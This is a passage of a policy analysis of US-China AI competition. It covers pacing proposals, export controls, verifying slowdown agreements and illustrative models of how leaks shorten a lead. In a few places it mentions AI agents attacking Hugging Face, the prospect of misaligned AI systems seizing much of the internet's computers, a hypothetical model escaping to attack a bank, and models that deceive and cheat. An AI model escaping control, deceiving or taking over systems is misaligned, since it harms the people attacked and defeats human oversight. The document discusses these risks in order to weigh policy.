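In his September 2026 essay on pacing, Amodei also asked the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry treated this one executive's views as American policy, calling the essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

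The state-run *Global Times* interviewed three Chinese researchers who also objected. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

These reactions show the message the Chinese government wants to send, which may differ from what it would accept in private talks. But Xiang's complaint describes the essay accurately. A proposal to slow down together is less attractive to a country if it would also hold that country back.

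President Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", according to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The columnist thinks that after years of American blacklists and export controls, Chinese officials fear AI safety will become another reason for restricting China. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give it more influence over AI rules.

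China has also responded to the restrictions in practical ways. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own chip supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up sooner, the restrictions will have led China to make more of its progress with its own technology, and American security can't slow that progress.

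### Allies who lost access

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, whether abroad or living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign and American users apart, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), companies and government agencies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

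The stated reason for the suspension was the models' hacking ability, not the American lead over China. The suspension was also short, and Anthropic had a newer Fable model on the market by September. But an ally that uses an American model to find flaws in its power grid now knows it could lose access to the model within days.

Most allies can't solve this problem by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources, run models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a backup.

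The best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions meant to protect American AI could bring Chinese companies more users. The restrictions could also make allies less willing to help protect the lead. The United States needs their help because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important equipment for producing advanced chips. The Toshiba sale to the Soviet Union showed how much one company in an allied country can weaken export controls.

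### What an agreement has to reveal

Two countries that agree to slow down have to be able to check on each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Both train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent. The paper concludes that such an agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. A simple version of that condition is:

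time to detect cheating + time to respond < time a cheat needs to gain a decisive lead

The table applies it to made-up numbers, in months.

| Situation | Time to detect | Time to respond | Time the cheat needs | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have good access | 4 | 5 | 12 | Yes, with 3 months to spare |
| Secrecy slows the inspectors | 8 | 5 | 12 | No |
| The cheat steals work that saves it 6 months | 4 | 5 | 6 | No |
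| AI doubles both sides' research speed | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | No, by half a month |

An agreement therefore needs both openness to inspectors and protection against theft. Without that protection, a country that stopped work could lose its best model to a rival that secretly continued. In the last row, faster research helps the cheating country more than the one responding, because inspectors still need four months. The time needed to cheat also shrinks if both countries keep adding chips during a pause.

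Some of the necessary disclosures reveal few secrets. Inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without learning how a company trains its models. But counting chips wouldn't be enough for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a country limited to 100,000 chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor research, including the methods that companies most want to hide.

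*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would support each other's independent efforts to check compliance, including information gathering, so neither would rely entirely on what the other chooses to disclose. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar commitment in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to monitor the other's missiles. Independent monitoring is harder for AI because a spy who can confirm that a company has stopped training may also be able to copy its training methods.

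Developers could reduce the conflict between secrecy and verification by keeping the contents of their files secret but revealing how many chips they have, which large models they have trained and what those models can do. They would need to design their secure data centres from the start so that inspectors could check these facts, because the shielding and limits on outgoing data in a finished SL5 building may also block inspection equipment.

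### A deal that doesn't keep China second

Any deal also has to give China a reason to sign, but equal limits on speed favour the leader. If China is six months behind and both countries slow to half speed, China needs 12 months instead of six to make up the same amount of progress. If both stop, China stays behind for as long as the deal lasts.

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein address this problem in an October 2026 proposal, written after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want the United States to be ready to threaten *throttling*, or holding back Chinese AI, and to give it up in exchange for pacing on both sides. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) had already argued that cooperation was the rational American response to Chinese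 progress.

In its policy paper, Anthropic wants restrictions to give the United States a large lead before safety talks. Salib would instead use the threat of restrictions to get an agreement that China could live with. Such an agreement could avoid leaving China permanently in second place by limiting how capable models may become instead of how fast each country progresses. China could then catch up by reaching the limit. The United States would have to accept losing its lead. Under the Baruch Plan, it was unwilling to do that with the atomic bomb until international control was in place.

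A threat to throttle also has to be believable. Chips suit this kind of bargaining better than secrets do, because the United States can license chip sales after a deal and stop if China cheats, but it can't take back a training method once Chinese engineers know it. If Chinese companies no longer want the chips the United States offers, though, the threat is weaker.

### The incident hotline

The US and Chinese governments have made modest agreements while restrictions tightened. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent said in November that the two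 sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed there that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. At the summit, Trump opposed global AI rules and Xi called for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

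New restrictions evidently didn't prevent an agreement that week. But neither the hotline nor the military agreement requires China to slow its AI development or accept inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the same point about a 2024 agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and says China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, but Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

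The AI hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick warning might persuade China that it was an accident. The warning would also reveal that the model existed and what it could do, so a government protecting a lead might delay it or leave out details. Officials also can't report an escape unless the company has told them about it. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

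## Protecting the lead compared with slowing down

Stopping leaks slows the leader's competitors but does not delay the leader's own next model. To give its safety researchers more time to prepare for that model, a company such as OpenAI has to slow its capability work while it is ahead, or move staff and chips from that work to safety.

### What would make a company slow down

Accidents sometimes force a company to stop. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. The company also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. But relying on accidents to force a stop would be risky, because a more capable model might do damage before anyone could react.

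A government can also order a stop. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). That order covered access to finished models, but to gain time for safety work, a government would have to restrict training or the company's internal use of new models.

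Unless an accident or an order makes them slow down, competition pushes companies to keep going. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Security is usually proposed as an alternative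 to slowing down, but here it was a reason for the delay.

A company could also stop on a trial basis. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggests that one company announce a halt to capability work, move its capability researchers to alignment and products, and resume if no other company follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition with its rivals. Irving doubts that it would be easier to have companies promise to pause if the others do, which some people prefer, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, and companies seldom do that.

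### How long a lead lasts when the leader slows

The illustrative model of the lead can show the effect of slowing down. In the model, the follower starts six months behind, makes 0.7 months of progress each month on its own, and gets the rest of its progress from leaks.

| Leader's speed | Leaks continue | Half the leaks stopped | All leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6-month lead after a year | 7.6-month lead after a year | 9.6-month lead after a year |
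| 70 percent | 3.3-month lead after a year | 4.4-month lead after a year | Lead stays at 6 months |
| 50 percent | Lead gone after 18 months | Lead gone after 22 months | Lead gone after 30 months |
| Stopped | Lead gone after 7.1 months | Lead gone after 7.8 months | Lead gone after 8.6 months |

If the leader stops, ending all leaks makes its lead last only about a month and a half longer, because the follower soon has little left to copy. If the leader continues at half speed, ending all leaks makes the lead last a year longer. At 70 percent of full speed, the leader either keeps its whole lead or loses almost half of it within a year, depending on the leaks.

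The 70 percent row also shows how protection lets a leader slow down without shrinking its lead. Without leaks, a leader at that speed finishes the year 3.6 months behind where it would have been at full speed, but its lead is still six months. At full speed, its lead would have grown by 3.6 months. The leader can use the months gained through protection to extend its lead or to slow down, but only slowing down gives its own researchers more time.

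Protection helps more if it starts well before the slowdown. Suppose the leader is a year away from building a dangerous model. It works at full speed for that year, then stops just before building the model and waits until the follower is about to catch up. The pause can last 7.1 months if leaks continue throughout, 9.6 months if security halves them from the start of the year, and 13.7 months if security ends them from the start of the year.

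If leaks continue, the leader gains more time by slowing down from the start than by stopping at the end, because a smaller gap leaves the follower less to copy. Slowing to about 55 percent of full speed from the first day delays the leader's arrival at the dangerous model by almost 10 months, nearly three months more than stopping at the end. With no leaks, both approaches gain 13.7 months.

Delays caused by security also matter less to a company that plans to slow down. If vetting and compartments slow research by 10 percent, a company that is racing loses some of its lead, while one that wants to run at 70 percent of full speed can count the 10 percent towards its planned slowdown. But this works only if the rules slow capability research at least as much as safety research. They may slow safety research more, since so many safety experiments need the newest model.

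### Spending the lead at the last moment

The writer Scott Alexander has made the best-known recent case for saving a lead and spending it late. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever their rivals do. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".) His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last decades. If nobody can arrange one, he falls back on Plan C:

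1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before they can build superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
3. They use their joint lead for alignment research. One company might have six months, or two companies might share two months.
4. They release their model at the last moment before a less careful company overtakes them.

Alexander would wait to slow down because alignment researchers could then study AI that is almost superintelligent and use its help. A month of that research might well be worth more than a month of today's. But in the model, waiting gains fewer months than slowing early unless security has already stopped the leaks. The AI's weights would also be extremely valuable by then, and the pause would end if a thief copied them on the first day.

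Stopping leaks only helps the companies get ahead. He adds that they also need good alignment teams, and that someone has to make sure they will actually spend the lead.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C is the same as racing in practice. He points out that under both plans, the people who consider themselves the good side speed up so that they have room to do good later. Plan C differs from racing in its last steps, which nobody can observe in advance. A rival in Beijing would see only a company going as fast as it could, and would probably respond to that.

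The lead available for slowing down may also be very short. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous post, interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a version of this plan and expects the company to end up with less than a month of lead. Anthropic could pause for longer only if OpenAI joined in. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree.

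However, these objections don't offer another plan if a global pause fails. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with most of the essay but considers this its strongest point. He thinks people don't have to choose between Plan A and Plan C, because most reasonable calls for companies to stop would help both.

A company could make its promise to pause more believable by deciding in advance what would trigger the pause and letting outsiders check. Otherwise its managers would have to decide whether to pause when they already had a finished model and a rival was a few weeks behind.

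### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei wants companies to slow down before that point. He gives two reasons in his September essay. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

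He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

His plan starts with evaluators inside each company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step matters most for the lead, because it would let American companies all slow down without overtaking each other.

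The November essay proposes a law with rules on risk assessment, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that powerful AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. So he combines a slower pace with tighter chip controls. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills and argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

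In the model, a six-month lead could be just about enough for the one-year delay Amodei hopes for. A leader working at half speed with no leaks would fall 15 months behind its full-speed schedule before the follower caught up. With leaks, it would fall only nine months behind. Both figures assume that all the leading American companies slow down equally.

Amodei also admits to a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. He thinks the company can do more to improve its competitors' safety practices when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade, because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

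### How much delay each measure would cause

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much Amodei's measures would slow AI down (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The table shows these estimates next to the illustrative figures for stopping leaks.

| Measure | Delay to the leader's own models | Effect on the lead |
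|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help with AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Shorter by up to the same amount |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks | Shorter by up to the same amount |
| Six-week delay to one main training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Almost none |
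| Halving leaks for a year | None | About 1.6 months longer |
| Ending all leaks for a year | None | 3.6 months longer |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

A six-week training delay has an estimated effect of only two to three days because the company's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, which the later run then uses. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is a lot to give up commercially, because customers compare the models on sale that month.

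The last two columns count different things in months, but a country can trade one for the other. The longer wait would shorten the American companies' lead by up to two months by the time AI could fully automate AI research. In the model, ending all leaks would restore those two months in about seven months, and halving leaks would do so in about 16. Even moderate security could therefore make up for the lead lost to a speed limit, if the companies had more than a year to put the security measures in place.

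### When no lead is long enough

Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but thinks Amodei's plan falls far short. He believes that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing confidently how to align superintelligence. The American lead is not close to that long, and even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in would be too short.

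Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. The group's recommended deal is the subject of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The group also sketched alternatives, which the website Timewell labels as follows:

- Plan A: a deal between the United States and China holds back superintelligence until 2040, instead of about 2030.
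- Plan B: the United States sabotages China's progress.
- Plan C: the leader spends some of its lead on safety.
- Plan D: everyone races at full speed.
- Plan S: development stops indefinitely.

Using security instead of slowing down is closest to Plan D with stronger security. Using it to prepare for a slowdown fits Plan C or Plan B. Lifland would turn to Plan B only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. Under that plan, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while slowing China down to gain more time.

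Under Plan A, a protected lead is almost useless because all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The plan depends instead on China's agreement.

The usefulness of security therefore depends on how long a slowdown has to last. If alignment needs six extra months, a well-protected lead might provide them, but if it needs ten years, security could at most give the two governments a little more time to negotiate. Neither Amodei nor Lifland can show how much time alignment needs, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

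Some people oppose any slowdown. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported pacing within a day of Amodei's September essay, but that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer if they slowed down. Parekh, who writes a newsletter for investors, agrees with Huang.

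There are better reasons to object to slowing down than the effect on Nvidia's sales. If only the careful companies slow down, the careless ones will gain ground. A pause may also delay dangerous AI by less time than the pause lasts, because companies can keep buying chips during it and catch up quickly afterward. Slowing down would also delay medical advances, and some people would die before those advances arrived. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

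The argument about careless companies is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, but a weaker one to a law that covers every American developer. Such a law still wouldn't cover Chinese developers. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Energy, manufacturing and engineering talent also affect how powerful a country is. If Bauschard is right, losing a few months of lead would matter less than opponents of a slowdown fear.

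### Chips instead of secrets

Parrack's October 2026 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, comes closest to directly answering whether the United States has room to slow down. He concludes that it does, because of its roughly ninefold advantage in compute. Parrack acknowledges that others, including Lennart Heim of RAND, made the point about compute before him. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the compute ratio at ten to one and growing.

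Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain is smaller than the ratio because researchers can't speed up a project in proportion to the number of experiments they run at once. His two figures fit a simple rule:

research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

By this rule, the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute as the Chinese company, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow, and it would still have 43 percent of its own compute left for safety and security.

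But if American companies are already 1.9 times as fast, the Chinese lag should be growing by almost half a month every month. Epoch AI measured an increase of only one month between October 2025 and May 2026. Leaks could explain the difference, in which case American companies have a large lead in chips but lose much of its benefit. Or compute may not yet increase research speed as much as Parrack estimates. He expects compute to matter more as AI systems do more of the research. CNAS (2025) similarly expected the capability gap to widen as chip controls took effect, but so far it has widened only slowly.

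Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies shared the country's chips equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. By the square-root rule, each would be only about a third faster, so it could slow down a little, but not by half.

Export controls might also fail while the United States is slowing down. China already buys many of its AI chips from domestic makers, and a longer slowdown gives those makers more time to improve. The lead in compute therefore supports a slowdown of a year or two better than one of ten years.

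The third risk is that the United States slows too much and accidentally lets China pull ahead. Parrack's case doesn't depend entirely on having the better model, because with nine times China's compute, the United States can run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several defenders against each attacker. If China spent half its compute on research and one American project matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. However, more workers don't always make up for a weaker model, and nine copies of GPT-5.6 Sol might still lose to one GPT-6 Astra, given how differently the two did on the simulated network Zero Energy.

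Even with all these chips, Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal most of it overnight. He counts time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing. Judging by the model, the order of slowing down and improving security matters. Suppose a company with a six-month lead spends a year building its defences, and leaks continue until it has finished. If it slows to half speed during that year, its lead will shrink to a month and a half. At 85 percent of full speed, it would still have more than four and a half months.
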